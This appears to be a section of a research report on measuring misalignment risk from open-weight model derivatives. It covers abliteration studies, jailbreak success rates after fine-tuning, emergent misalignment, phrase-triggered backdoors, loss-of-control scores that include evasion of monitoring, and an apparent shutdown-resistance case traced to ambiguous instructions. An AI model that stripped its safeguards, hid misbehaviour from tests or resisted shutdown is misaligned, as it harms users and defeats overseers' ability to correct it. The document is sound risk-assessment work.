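Removing refusals might still change a model's other dispositions by accident. Abliteration finds a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing, then alters the weights so that the model no longer expresses it. If that direction is also involved in another trait, such as caution, the change will affect more than refusals. Fafuła (2026) tested this in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* with a task that gave the models nothing to refuse.

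The experiment compared Google's Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (30 billion) with abliterated versions of each, both made by huihui-ai. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and the transcript of a debate, then predicted whether a share on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. It also gave its reasons, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a one-sentence criticism of its own decision. The four models each made 5,400 decisions (60 shares over 18 weeks, repeated five times), for a total of 21,600. The unmodified models never refused. Weekly share movements are close to unpredictable, so a consistent difference between parent and derivative should reflect inclination rather than skill.

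| Change after abliteration | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "up" calls | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Average stated confidence, on a scale of 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Calls with a one-week horizon | almost no change | about 95% to about 55% |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The rise in optimism is the best-supported result. Fafuła registered the prediction in advance, and in each family the abliterated models were more optimistic than their parents in 16 of the 18 weeks. A rising market cannot explain the difference, because parent and derivative were given the same evidence and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell.

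Gemma's average confidence fell by less than a hundredth of the scale, so the changes in confidence were more uneven than "opposite directions" suggests. The results did not confirm Fafuła's registered prediction that abliteration would make very low confidence rarer. The finding about doubt words is exploratory because the list of words was made after the run.

None of this shows a misaligned goal. A model that predicts more rises is not trying to make shares rise. The task gave it no way to influence the market and did not set its operator's interests against any of its own. An investor who relied on the abliterated model could still lose money because its judgement is biased. Fafuła notes that the shift may be a general increase in positivity, which would fit Hunter's description of the bubbly models. Fafuła also notes that the experiment covers one producer's method, one role and one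 language, Polish.

An assessor cannot assume that a model with its refusals removed will pass every test its parent passed. The files that come with the weights can also affect the results. Huihui-ai's Gemma download included an outdated chat template (the file that formats the prompt), which garbled the instructions. Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the parent's template, which was right for isolating the effect of abliteration. But someone who ran the files as posted would still be giving the model garbled instructions.

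### How fine-tuning changes behaviour nobody meant to change

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the fine-tuner doesn't intend it. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on six datasets, then tried to get harmful answers from each version using three automated jailbreaks, which construct prompts that get around refusals. The attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time on average against the original model, and 20.0% to 21.7% of the time against the versions fine-tuned on general instructions or on engineering, legal or cybersecurity material. The rate rose to 42.5% and 61.7% for the two versions fine-tuned on harmful requests with compliant answers.

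The increases after harmless training are small enough to be noise. The reported success rates for individual attacks are all consistent with 80 prompts per attack, so the rise of 2.9 points after legal or cybersecurity training would be seven more successes in 240 attempts. In earlier work, Qi and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect. After they fine-tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca, the same set of general instructions, its rate of harmful answers to direct requests rose from under 1% to about 16%. The two experiments used different models and measures, and Pandey and colleagues deliberately stopped training early, so the loss of safeguards probably depends a good deal on these details.

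Pandey and colleagues also tested for changes in what they call persona, including toxicity, honesty, gender bias and emotional reasoning. These changed little, even in the models they had trained on harmful requests. Eroded safeguards therefore make a derivative less restricted, but do not by themselves make it accidentally altered in any deeper way.

A more serious possibility is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the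 original GPT-4o gave none. An open-weight Qwen model trained on the same examples gave such answers only a few percent of the time.

"Emergent Misalignment" reports two control experiments that help separate misaligned derivatives from those that only refuse less. In one, the training examples contained the same insecure code that had made a model misaligned, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The misalignment disappeared, so the apparent intention behind the examples matters as well as their content. In the other, a model trained to accept harmful requests complied with far more of them than the insecure-code model did, but was much less likely to give misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Losing refusals and acquiring harmful dispositions are therefore different changes, produced by different training data.

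Later work made the effect stronger and easier to study. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers from open-weight models up to 40% of the time. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified a pattern of activity inside a model that is associated with toxic characters in text, and found that it became stronger after training on harmful examples. Their explanation is that the model can already imitate a malicious character, and the narrow examples make that character its default. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the change.

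This is the best evidence that a fine-tuner could produce a misaligned derivative without meaning to, but it has two large gaps. The misaligned behaviour consists mostly of answers to questions, which falls far short of carrying out a plan against an operator. The researchers also chose consistently bad training data, and nobody has measured how often ordinary fine-tuners on Hugging Face use anything similar. Fine-tunes on carelessly collected data probably pose more of the risk than refusal removals do, but the counts of uncensored models leave out those fine-tunes.

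### Testing for goals directly

To find out whether a derivative is misaligned, the assessor has to test it in situations where deceiving people, avoiding shutdown or gaining access would help it, but nobody has asked it to do those things. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), for example, measures how readily AI agents pursue instrumental behaviours, which are steps that would be useful for almost any goal, such as acquiring resources.

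Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, provide the most complete set. They use 29 tasks to score a model on misaligned motive (self-preservation and power-seeking, for example), on its capability to do harm, and on its ability to evade monitoring. They then multiply:

loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion.

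Because the factors multiply, a model scores low if any one of them is close to zero. This matches the definition of a misaligned deployment fairly well, since the definition requires both unintended ends and the ability to do serious harm. A compliance test is not enough under this formula, because compliance with harmful requests is not one of the factors.

Huang and colleagues checked the score against 400 simulated cases in which a model could complete a harmful objective without a monitor noticing. Across 13 models, the score correlated at 0.84 with the average failure rate. This is encouraging but not quite independent confirmation, because they built each scenario by combining aspects that the score already measures. When they treated each pairing of a model with a scenario as a separate data point, the correlation was 0.57. The score is also not a probability, so an assessor can use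 it to rank a derivative against its parent but cannot use it directly in a risk calculation.

All 13 models are developers' own releases. An assessor most needs a comparison of derivatives downloaded from a hub with their parents on tests of this kind, but none of the studies discussed here includes one. The closest comparison in Huang and colleagues' results is between Qwen models with their reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning increased misaligned motives along with capability, so the same weights can score differently depending on how the operator runs them.

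A derivative that follows instructions slightly less well than its parent could fail a shutdown test without any desire to keep running. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) examined a model that appeared to resist shutdown and traced the behavior to ambiguous instructions. The model had a task to finish, and the resistance went away when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority.

### The case for leaving derivatives out

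Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cover misuse and accidents in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* but leave out loss of control. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models. They omit loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release would, and they say they will add it if such evidence appears.

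Much of the evidence supports them. Compliance tests show that removing refusals makes misuse easier. Fafuła found a bias in judgement, and Pandey and colleagues saw little change in persona. Even emergent misalignment first appeared in a closed model, GPT-4o, which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service. If fine-tuning can misalign closed models in the same way, openness itself is not the cause.

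Their claim is comparative, though, unlike a deployment-counted estimate. Suppose a derivative of an open model and a customer's fine-tuned version of a closed model each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being misaligned. Tse and colleagues would be right that open release has not made any single system worse, but both systems would still belong in the count.

A lack of evidence for misalignment also means little when few people have tested for it. Researchers have mostly tested for dangerous goals in models as their developers released them, and those tests could not have revealed a problem that arises in derivatives. A company that hosts fine-tuning can inspect the data, test the resulting model and withdraw it, while the developer of an open-weight model may never learn that a derivative exists.

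Tse and colleagues acknowledge some of this elsewhere in the framework. They list the erosion of safeguards by harmless fine-tuning as an accident risk, describe community fine-tuning as a source of unpredictable behaviour, and include loss of control among the red lines that should stop a release. Their omission is a sensible guide to what an open-weight developer should work on first. It is also a good reason not to assign models with refusals removed a high chance of being misaligned, though it does not justify setting that chance at zero.

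### What to measure, and on how many derivatives

Since the published evidence cannot supply that figure, the assessor has to test a sample. No standard procedure exists for this. The following one combines the methods above:

1. Divide the inventory into refusal removals, other fine-tunes and merges, and draw a random sample from each. Filter 10a Labs' 3,471 originals down to the lineage in question to get a list of refusal removals to sample from. Spot-check a few repackagings.
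2. Run each derivative and its parent on the same tasks with the same tools and settings. Check the exact text that reaches each model, so that a faulty template does not pass for a change in the weights.
3. Measure compliance with harmful requests, and use the result only in the misuse estimate.
4. Give the models ordinary instructions and measure whether they deceive, resist shutdown or seek access that the task does not require. Rewrite any ambiguous instructions and test again.
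5. Measure whether the derivative is capable enough to do serious harm with the access its operators are likely to give it.
6. Call a derivative newly misaligned only if it passes the capability threshold and behaves clearly worse than its parent, and does so again on fresh tasks. If the parent behaves just as badly, record an inherited flaw.

The repetition in the last step reduces false positives from chance. If the assessor tests 300 derivatives, none of which differs from its parent, and flags any difference significant at the 5% level, they will flag about 15.

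Each model also needs enough trials. A derivative that misbehaves in 5% of situations has a 36% chance of showing no misbehavior in 20 independent trials, but only a 0.6% chance in 100. Asking the same question 100 times does not provide 100 independent trials, so Fafuła calculated the uncertainty from 18 weeks rather than from thousands of separate decisions.

Suppose the assessor finds no misaligned derivatives at all. If a share p of the whole group is misaligned, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is approximately

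p = 3 ÷ n.

By the statistical rule of three, an assessor who finds no misaligned derivatives in a sample of 300 can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the group is misaligned. In a group of 3,471, up to about 35 derivatives could still be misaligned.

The rule assumes that the tests catch every misaligned derivative in the sample. If they catch only a fraction s of them, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (s × n).

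| Derivatives tested, none found misaligned | Upper limit if tests catch all | Upper limit if tests catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% (about 170 of 3,471) | 10% (about 350) |
| 300 | 1% (about 35) | 2% (about 70) |
| 1,000 | 0.3% (about 10) | 0.6% (about 20) |

The assessor can estimate s by adding to the sample some models known to be misaligned, such as those built to study emergent misalignment, and counting how many the tests detect. This works for open misbehaviour, but it provides little evidence about whether the tests would detect a model that behaves well whenever it might be under test, or a sabotaged model that misbehaves only when triggered. Betley and colleagues trained a model of the latter kind, which gave misaligned answers only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. For such hidden misalignment, s could be close to zero, and then finding no misaligned models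 in the sample sets no useful limit on how common they are.

A reasonable target for a popular lineage is a sample of 300 models from each type of modification. If a smaller lineage has fewer than 300 of a type, the assessor can test all of them. Each type needs its own sample because a clean result for refusal removals is not evidence about merges. If one person made all 300 models with one tool, they are closer to a single observation than to 300, so the assessor should sample across producers and methods in proportion to their share of the list.

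The 1% is a ceiling, not a best guess. If the assessor starts by treating every possible share as equally likely, the average estimate after 300 clean tests is 1 in 302, or about 0.3%. To support a ceiling of one in a thousand, the figure in the earlier counting example, the assessor would need about 3,000 clean tests.

Sampling is much less useful for estimating the chance that at least one derivative is misaligned. If exactly one of the 3,471 derivatives were misaligned, a random sample would have to include 3,298 of them, or 95%, to have a 95% chance of containing it.

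## Measuring how many copies run, for how long and with what access

A misaligned derivative can cause harm only after someone downloads it, starts it and gives it work, which rarely happens for most published models. When *Economies of Open Intelligence* examined Hugging Face, 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads, and the other million or more shared the remaining 2.4%. The hub has kept growing, and *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2.67 million public model repositories in February 2026. An assessor who weights every file equally is mostly counting models that hardly anyone runs.

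Reactor analysts avoid this problem by counting reactor-years of operation. The equivalent here is the system-year, which is one system running for a year, or two systems running for six months each. A system is a model together with the tools and permissions that one operator gives it. It runs whenever it is ready to take requests. Exposure is then

exposure = sum over all systems of (t × c × a),

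where t is the time the system runs, in years. The capability term c is 1 if the system is capable enough to do serious harm and 0 if it isn't. The access weight a runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for a system that can execute code or spend money without anyone's approval. This formula is an adaptation of nuclear practice, since AI has no standard measure of exposure.

Suppose 1,200 people each run a derivative on a laptop for two hours a day, and only chat with it. That comes to 100 system-years per year, which an access weight of 0.05 reduces to an exposure of 5. Another derivative runs day and night as an agent in 20 companies, with full access to their payment systems, for an exposure of 20. The second derivative has four times the exposure of the first on a sixtieth of the machines. If the laptop model is too weak to do serious harm, its exposure is zero.

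Nobody can directly observe how many copies in a whole lineage are running, for how long or with what access, because open-weight models have no central point where anyone could monitor their use (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). The assessor therefore has to combine several indirect measures.

### Downloads and likes

Download counts are the easiest figures to get, but they measure requests to a server. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for certain files in a repository. By default, the main one is config.json, a small text file that describes the model. The count includes HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without transferring it, so a program can add a "download" without fetching any weights.

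The hub uses a different rule for GGUF, a file format popular for running models on home computers. It counts each GGUF file separately because one file usually contains a complete model. Repackagers often put a dozen versions at different precisions in one repository, so somebody who copies the whole repository adds a dozen downloads, though Hugging Face notes that most people take only one file. Download totals can also fall. A reply in the company's forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* advises treating any drop as a revision of the counter.

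Automated software inflates download counts further. The testing system for vLLM, a program for serving models, downloads OPT-125M, a small, old Meta model that few people use for anything else. To reduce such effects, *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts at most one download per user per day and, for some analyses, ignores downloads of models more than a year old. The first correction suits an exposure estimate, but the second would be a mistake because people may keep running a model long after its first year.

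Other errors make download counts too low. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, point out that a company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and never contact the hub again. Cloud providers may also keep their own copies. Download counts therefore tend to overstate the use of small models, which test scripts fetch constantly, and to understate the largest deployments.

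Lambert and Brand nevertheless find that downloads correlate strongly with their other usage data, though the correlation holds better for broad trends than for individual model families. By March 2026, Meta's Llama models had 476 million cumulative downloads, second only to Qwen. But in January, none of them were among the ten open models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hosted models.

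The assessor should add the downloads of each repackaged version of a modified model to those of the modified model itself. Download figures can also help the assessor decide which accounts to investigate first. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads of models with weakened safeguards.

Likes are an even less informative measure of exposure, because a like shows only that a user clicked a button. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) notes that a niche model can have few downloads but a high ratio of likes to downloads. A popular model that runs inside a company's software may get no likes from the people using it. Likes are mainly useful as a check on downloads. If a model has a million downloads and three likes, scripts probably made most of those downloads.

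### Applications that name a model

Software built on a model is better evidence that somebody intended to run it. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications from 44,705 candidate repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A quarter of the applications were explicitly malicious.

The types of application also give some idea of how much access the models have, which download counts cannot. General-purpose chatbots make up 37% of the applications, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software make up 16% each. A chatbot may only exchange text with its user, whereas a cybersecurity tool may run commands on other people's machines. The assessor could use these categories to set rough access weights, then read the code of a sample to see what the applications can do.

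One model family, Dolphin, powers 499 of the applications, or 30%. Its main advantage is that programmers can install it with a single command from the registry of Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware. Models by huihui-ai power only 109 applications, under 7%, even though other people's repackaged versions of them make up about 14% of the repositories 10a Labs found. Counting repositories instead of applications would rank these two producers in the opposite order.

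New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before Heretic increased the supply of modified models, so Heretic was not the original cause. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Ollama's registry becoming more developed, and 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their documentation, compared with 14% that mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. This doesn't establish that Ollama was the cause, because 10a Labs did not compare these applications with ones built on ordinary models, which may have multiplied just as fast. Either way, an assessor forecasting exposure should give more weight to how easily people can install a derivative than to how many similar ones exist.

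An application's code can be on GitHub whether it is an abandoned weekend project or something that thousands of people run every day. The 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars (bookmarks by other users) in total, an average of seven each, which suggests that most have a small audience. The search also missed private code, and GitHub's limit of 1,000 results per query cut off some of the Chinese and Japanese searches.

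### What a scan of the internet found

A scan can detect machines that are running. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, but the owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of the security research group SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, looked for such machines over 293 days. It recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (machines reachable at an internet address) in 130 countries.

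| Finding | Share or number of hosts |
|---|---|
| Observed more than 100 times | 13%, producing nearly 76% of observations |
| Observed exactly once | 36%, producing under 1% of observations |
| Advertised tool use | over 48% |
| Ran a standard "uncensored" prompt template | at least 201 |
| Combined high capability with steady availability | 5,000, with average uptime of 87% |

The total of 175,108 is a poor estimate of how many hosts were running at once. The observations average about 24,700 a day, and more than a third of the hosts appeared only once. Some computers may also have been counted as several hosts, since home internet connections often change address.

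The 5,000 steady hosts give a firmer figure of about 4,350 host-years per year at 87% uptime. Each was running 1.8 models on average, so counting every running model separately would give about 7,800 model-years. This is the closest published figure to a direct measurement of exposure, although it covers all models, not just derivatives with changed behaviour.

The 48% tool-use figure is closer to an upper limit on the share of hosts with tool access than to an estimate of it. In Ollama, the tool-use label means that a model can produce requests to use tools in the right format. Whether any tools are connected depends on the software around the model. SentinelLABS interprets the figure more strongly, as evidence that these hosts are set up to interact with other software, such as file systems.

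SentinelLABS counted 201 hosts with uncensored prompt templates, text that accompanies the user's request and instructs the model to disregard its safeguards. It calls 201 a lower bound on hosts with these templates, because it could see only the prompts that hosts revealed. The figure is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the number of hosts running models with their refusals removed, since anyone can use such a template with an unmodified original release, and somebody running an abliterated model doesn't need one. To count the hosts running modified models, the assessor would need to match the names of the models on each host against the inventory of derivatives. SentinelLABS reports the models by family, which is too coarse for this.

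A scan of this kind misses most private use, including every Ollama installation with the default setting, every machine behind a company firewall and everyone who uses different software. The hosts it finds may be unusual, since their owners either chose to offer public access or exposed them by mistake. Their access weights could also be higher than average, because strangers can send them instructions.

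Of the compressed formats observed in the scan, 72% were 4-bit versions, which store each weight in about a quarter of the usual space. People who run models at home mostly run repackaged versions such as these, so an exposure estimate that ignored them would miss much of the actual use.

### Hosted services

Some derivatives reach users who never download a model. Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, offers models that have had their refusals removed. Users can access them through a web browser or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests). According to Gizmodo, the company's latest model is based on GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model from Z.ai. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that the company markets it for cybersecurity testing and has not yet introduced robust identity checks.

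Another service, Venice.ai, offers 144 models, from mainstream ones to some without refusals. 10a Labs found that Venice had commissioned its own Dolphin model, and that 77 GitHub repositories use either that model or Venice's API. Venice also sells access to a GLM model modified with Heretic.

An inventory of files would list each model hosted by such a service once, if at all. To measure exposure, the assessor should count each customer's application as a separate system, because each has its own tools and permissions. If 1,000 companies connect one hosted derivative to their software for a full year, it contributes 1,000 system-years before weighting. All 1,000 applications rely on the same weights, which affects the chance that several fail together.

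The companies that run these services have the best data on use. Abliteration.ai promises on its page *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API* to retain none of its customers' inputs or outputs, so nobody could later inspect what the model did for them. But it charges by volume, so it must at least count the tokens it processes. A regulator or researcher could ask for those totals and the number of active customers without seeing any conversations.

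Public traffic figures cover only part of this market. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejected OpenRouter as a general measure because its users and models are limited and its figures favour models that have no API elsewhere. Tokens also measure activity rather than the number of systems. One agent working through a large codebase can use more tokens in an afternoon than a hundred people chatting. Traffic figures and scans can also produce different rankings. Llama was the most common family on the hosts SentinelLABS found but was absent from OpenRouter's top ten. An assessor should estimate home use and hosted use separately, then add the two.

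### The capability cut-off

The capability term excludes systems too weak to do serious harm, whatever their dispositions. This could exclude a large part of the total, because 41% of 10a Labs' entries have only three to eight billion parameters. Among the mainstream releases that Lambert and Brand track, models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads.

Small models can already use tools, but they have trouble with longer tasks. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026) describes one developer's tests of Google's Gemma 4 on a laptop. The smallest version passed all 14 tests of individual tool calls. In an agent loop, where the model has to choose a series of actions, it passed three of six tests, or five when allowed to reason first. Six tests are too few for a reliable rate, and none measured the ability to cause harm. The results still suggest that an assessor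 should not exclude models merely because they are small.

The best open models need equipment that few individuals own. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a September 2026 report by Mozilla. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the vLLM software project recommends running it on at least eight Nvidia GB300 processors. On the benchmark index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below it.

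The most capable derivatives are therefore likely to run in companies, universities and hosted services, and much less often on laptops. There is already evidence that some could do serious harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Abliteration.ai's hosted model is a derivative of GLM-5.3. An assessor would struggle to justify c = 0 for it, whether or not its dispositions differ from its parent's.

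The gap between open and closed models partly determines how quickly other derivatives will cross the cut-off. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap in cybersecurity is more relevant to the capacity for harm than the gap in general scores. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October.

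The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months, because Chinese developers have less access to advanced processors and American companies are making it harder to train on their models' outputs. The assessor should use a range of perhaps three to nine months.

The cut-off should be a score on tests of dangerous capability, taken with the tools an operator would realistically provide. A limit based on parameter count would soon be out of date. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year. If closed models first pass the chosen test in June 2026, the best open models would pass it between September 2026 and March 2027, and models that run on consumer graphics cards would pass it by about June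 2027. A risk estimate covering 2027 and 2028 should therefore include small derivatives for most of that period, even if all of today's small derivatives fail the test.

An old eight-billion-parameter model does not improve when a better one comes out, so each derivative needs its own result. Better software around a model can raise that result without changing the weights, which is a reason to repeat the tests at least once a year. The required score can also rise. If most organisations fix security holes faster, for example, an attack that would cause serious damage in 2026 might achieve little in 2028.

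### From downloads to system-years

An assessor who has only a download count can still make a rough conversion. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), a blog post from the security company Alice, puts downloads of abliterated models in the millions but gives no exact total. The calculation below assumes one million downloads in a year, and anyone with a better figure can scale the result in proportion.

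The final column shows exposure, in weighted system-years, when one assumption moves from its low to its high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installations per download | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 to 100 |
| Share of installations that stay in use | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 to 100 |
| Share of the year that each one runs | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.87 | 4 to 348 |
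| Share above the capability cut-off | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 8 to 200 |
| Average access weight | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 10 to 96 |

With the middle values, a million downloads produce 200,000 installations, of which 40,000 stay in use. Each runs for a tenth of the year, or 2.4 hours a day, which gives 4,000 system-years in total. Only 5% of these are above the capability cut-off, which leaves 200 system-years, and the access weight reduces this to 40.

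Most of these values are guesses, but four of the high ones have some support. Business Standard (2026) reports Mozilla's finding that 51% of organisations adopting open models put them into production. In the SentinelLABS scan, 0.87 is the uptime of the steadiest hosts, and 0.48 is the share of hosts that advertised tool use. The value of 0.25 comes from counting every model with at least ten billion parameters as capable enough.

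Running time has the widest range, with a high value 87 times its low value, compared with 25 times for capability and about 10 times for each of the other factors. A few large deployments could also raise the middle result from 40 to 240. This would happen if one download in a hundred ended up on 100 machines, adding an average of one installation per download.

The estimate ranges from about 0.01 system-years with all five assumptions set low to about 26,000 with all five set high. The assessor can narrow this range by testing the first three assumptions on a larger group of models. The releases that Lambert and Brand track gained about 1.7 billion downloads in the year to March 2026. With the low values, only about 42,500 copies of these models would be running worldwide at any moment. The 5,000 steady hosts in the scan would then be about a tenth of the total, which is hard to believe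 because scans miss most installations. With the high values, 370 million copies would be running at any moment, or about one for every 22 people on Earth. The middle values give 6.8 million, which is at least plausible, though the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

The most useful new data would come from a survey asking people who downloaded a random sample of derivatives whether they still run the model, for how many hours a week and with which tools. Even a few hundred answers would replace the weakest guess in the calculation. The survey would need to include companies as well as hobbyists, since one company running a capable derivative all year could matter more to the estimate than thousands of people who tried a small one once.

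## Computing the total when derivatives share causes of failure

An assessor can estimate how likely a derivative is to be misaligned by testing a sample, and can use usage data to estimate how much derivatives run. Combining these estimates into a total for a release is hard because derivatives can share causes of failure. They all start from the same weights, many producers use the same tools, and a repackaging behaves almost exactly like its source. A flaw in the original release could therefore appear in a thousand copies at once, and an assessor who treats those failures as independent will get the wrong answer.

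A *shared cause* of failure, such as an inherited flaw, affects many derivatives at once. A *private cause* comes from a single modification. Choosing a counting rule mostly means guessing how many private causes there are.

### Four ways to count

The simplest approach is to count a release and all its derivatives once. An inherited flaw is a single event no matter how many people download the model, and uploading another mirror doesn't inflate the count. However, this approach misses flaws introduced by later modifications. For example, fine-tuning a well-behaved release on reckless medical advice may produce a misaligned model.

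Counting each distinct modification allows for that. Every fine-tune, merge or refusal removal is a new chance for something to go wrong, while repackaging the result adds no further chance. But this rule overcounts when producers use the same tool. If Heretic had a fault that changed models' dispositions, the fault would affect hundreds of derivatives and be counted hundreds of times.

Counting every repository takes the least judgement, so two assessors who crawl a hub on the same day should get nearly the same number. It also accounts for packaging mistakes, such as the outdated chat template in one abliterated Gemma download, since each upload can introduce new ones. But most repackagings come from a few automated accounts, so the count depends heavily on how much those accounts upload.

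An assessor can also count by exposure, meaning the number of runs, which matters most when failures are partly random. A language model's output usually involves some chance, so identical copies can behave differently on the same task. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times if more than a billion people ran agents continuously. A billion independent runs would produce one such failure on average, with a 63% chance of at least one, whether the runs came from one file or a thousand.

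Measuring such a rate directly would take billions of runs. Yang and colleagues instead alter a model's weights so that the rare output becomes common, then correct the estimate for that change. On GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model, they needed only 128 samples per estimate once they had trained the altered version. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The largest model they tested has about 2.6 billion parameters, and the events included the presence of particular tokens, so nobody can yet use the method to estimate how often an agent will deceive its operator.

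The drawback of counting by exposure is that the data are poor. The estimate for a million downloads ranged from about 0.01 to 26,000 weighted system-years, and any total based on it will be just as uncertain.

### The expected number and the chance of at least one

From the same list, an assessor can calculate the expected number of misaligned deployments or the chance that there is at least one. The expected number is a plain sum:

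expected number = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ,

where rᵢ is the chance that deployment i is misaligned. The sum is correct however strongly the deployments depend on one another. Suppose two copies each have a 1% chance. If they always fail together, there is a 1% chance that both are misaligned, and the average is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. If they are independent, there is a 1.98% chance that exactly one is misaligned and a 0.01% chance that both are, and the average is again 0.02.

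The chance of at least one failure is 1% for the first pair and 1.99% for the second. The difference hardly matters with two copies, but it grows as the number of copies increases.

To calculate it for a lineage, let q be the chance of a shared cause that makes every copy misaligned. Let N be the number of separate private causes and p the chance that each one occurs. The lineage has no misaligned copy only if the shared cause is absent, which has probability 1 − q, and all N private causes are absent too. If the causes are independent of one another, the second probability is (1 − p)^N. Multiplying the two and subtracting the result from 1 gives

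P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^N.

N is the number of separate chances for something to go wrong after release, which may be far smaller than the number of files. The formula simplifies models that reactor analysts use. Applying it to derivatives is an illustration, not established practice.

### A worked release

An invented release has 300 modifications and 720 repackagings of them, matching the average of 2.4 repackagings per original in 10a Labs' data. The values used here for q (1%) and p (0.1%) are also made up. The assessor might notice that the 300 modifications come from only 12 recipes, each a combination of tool, settings and training data that several producers share. If all modifications from the same recipe fail together, N is 12.

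| What can fail separately | N | Chance of at least one | Average number misaligned, if any are |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lineage as a whole | 1 | 1.1% | 1,020 |
| Each recipe | 12 | 2.2% | 514 |
| Each modification, with its repackagings | 300 | 26.7% | 42 |
| Each file | 1,020 | 64.3% | 17 |

The chance of at least one rises almost sixtyfold from the first row to the last. If all 1,020 copies run, the expected number of misaligned copies is about 11.2 in every row, because each copy has the same chance of being misaligned:

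1,020 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) = 11.2.

Both can be true, as the last column shows, because failure is rare but affects every copy when the copies fail together. If they fail separately, some failure is likely, but usually in only a few copies.

The same calculation with other values of q and p:

| q | p | N = 12 | N = 300 | N = 1,020 | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 26.7% | 64.3% | 11.2 |
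| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 26.0% | 64.0% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 67.6% | 103 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1.1% | 3.9% | 10.6% | 10.3 |
| 1% | 1% | 12.2% | 95.1% | over 99.9% | 20.3 |

Making the inherited flaw a hundred times likelier, from 0.1% to 10%, multiplies the expected number of failures by about 50, but with 300 private causes it raises the chance of at least one failure only from 26.0% to 33.3%. Making private causes a hundred times likelier only doubles the expected number, but it raises the chance of at least one failure from 3.9% to 95.1%.

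When the probabilities are small, the chance that at least one copy fails is roughly q + Np, and the expected number of failures is roughly N(q + p). Private causes therefore contribute more than shared causes to the chance of at least one failure once N exceeds q ÷ p, which is only 10 in the original example. They contribute more to the expected number only if p is larger than q. An assessor who can fund one more study should use it to estimate p if the goal is to improve the first figure and, in this example, q if the goal is to improve the second.

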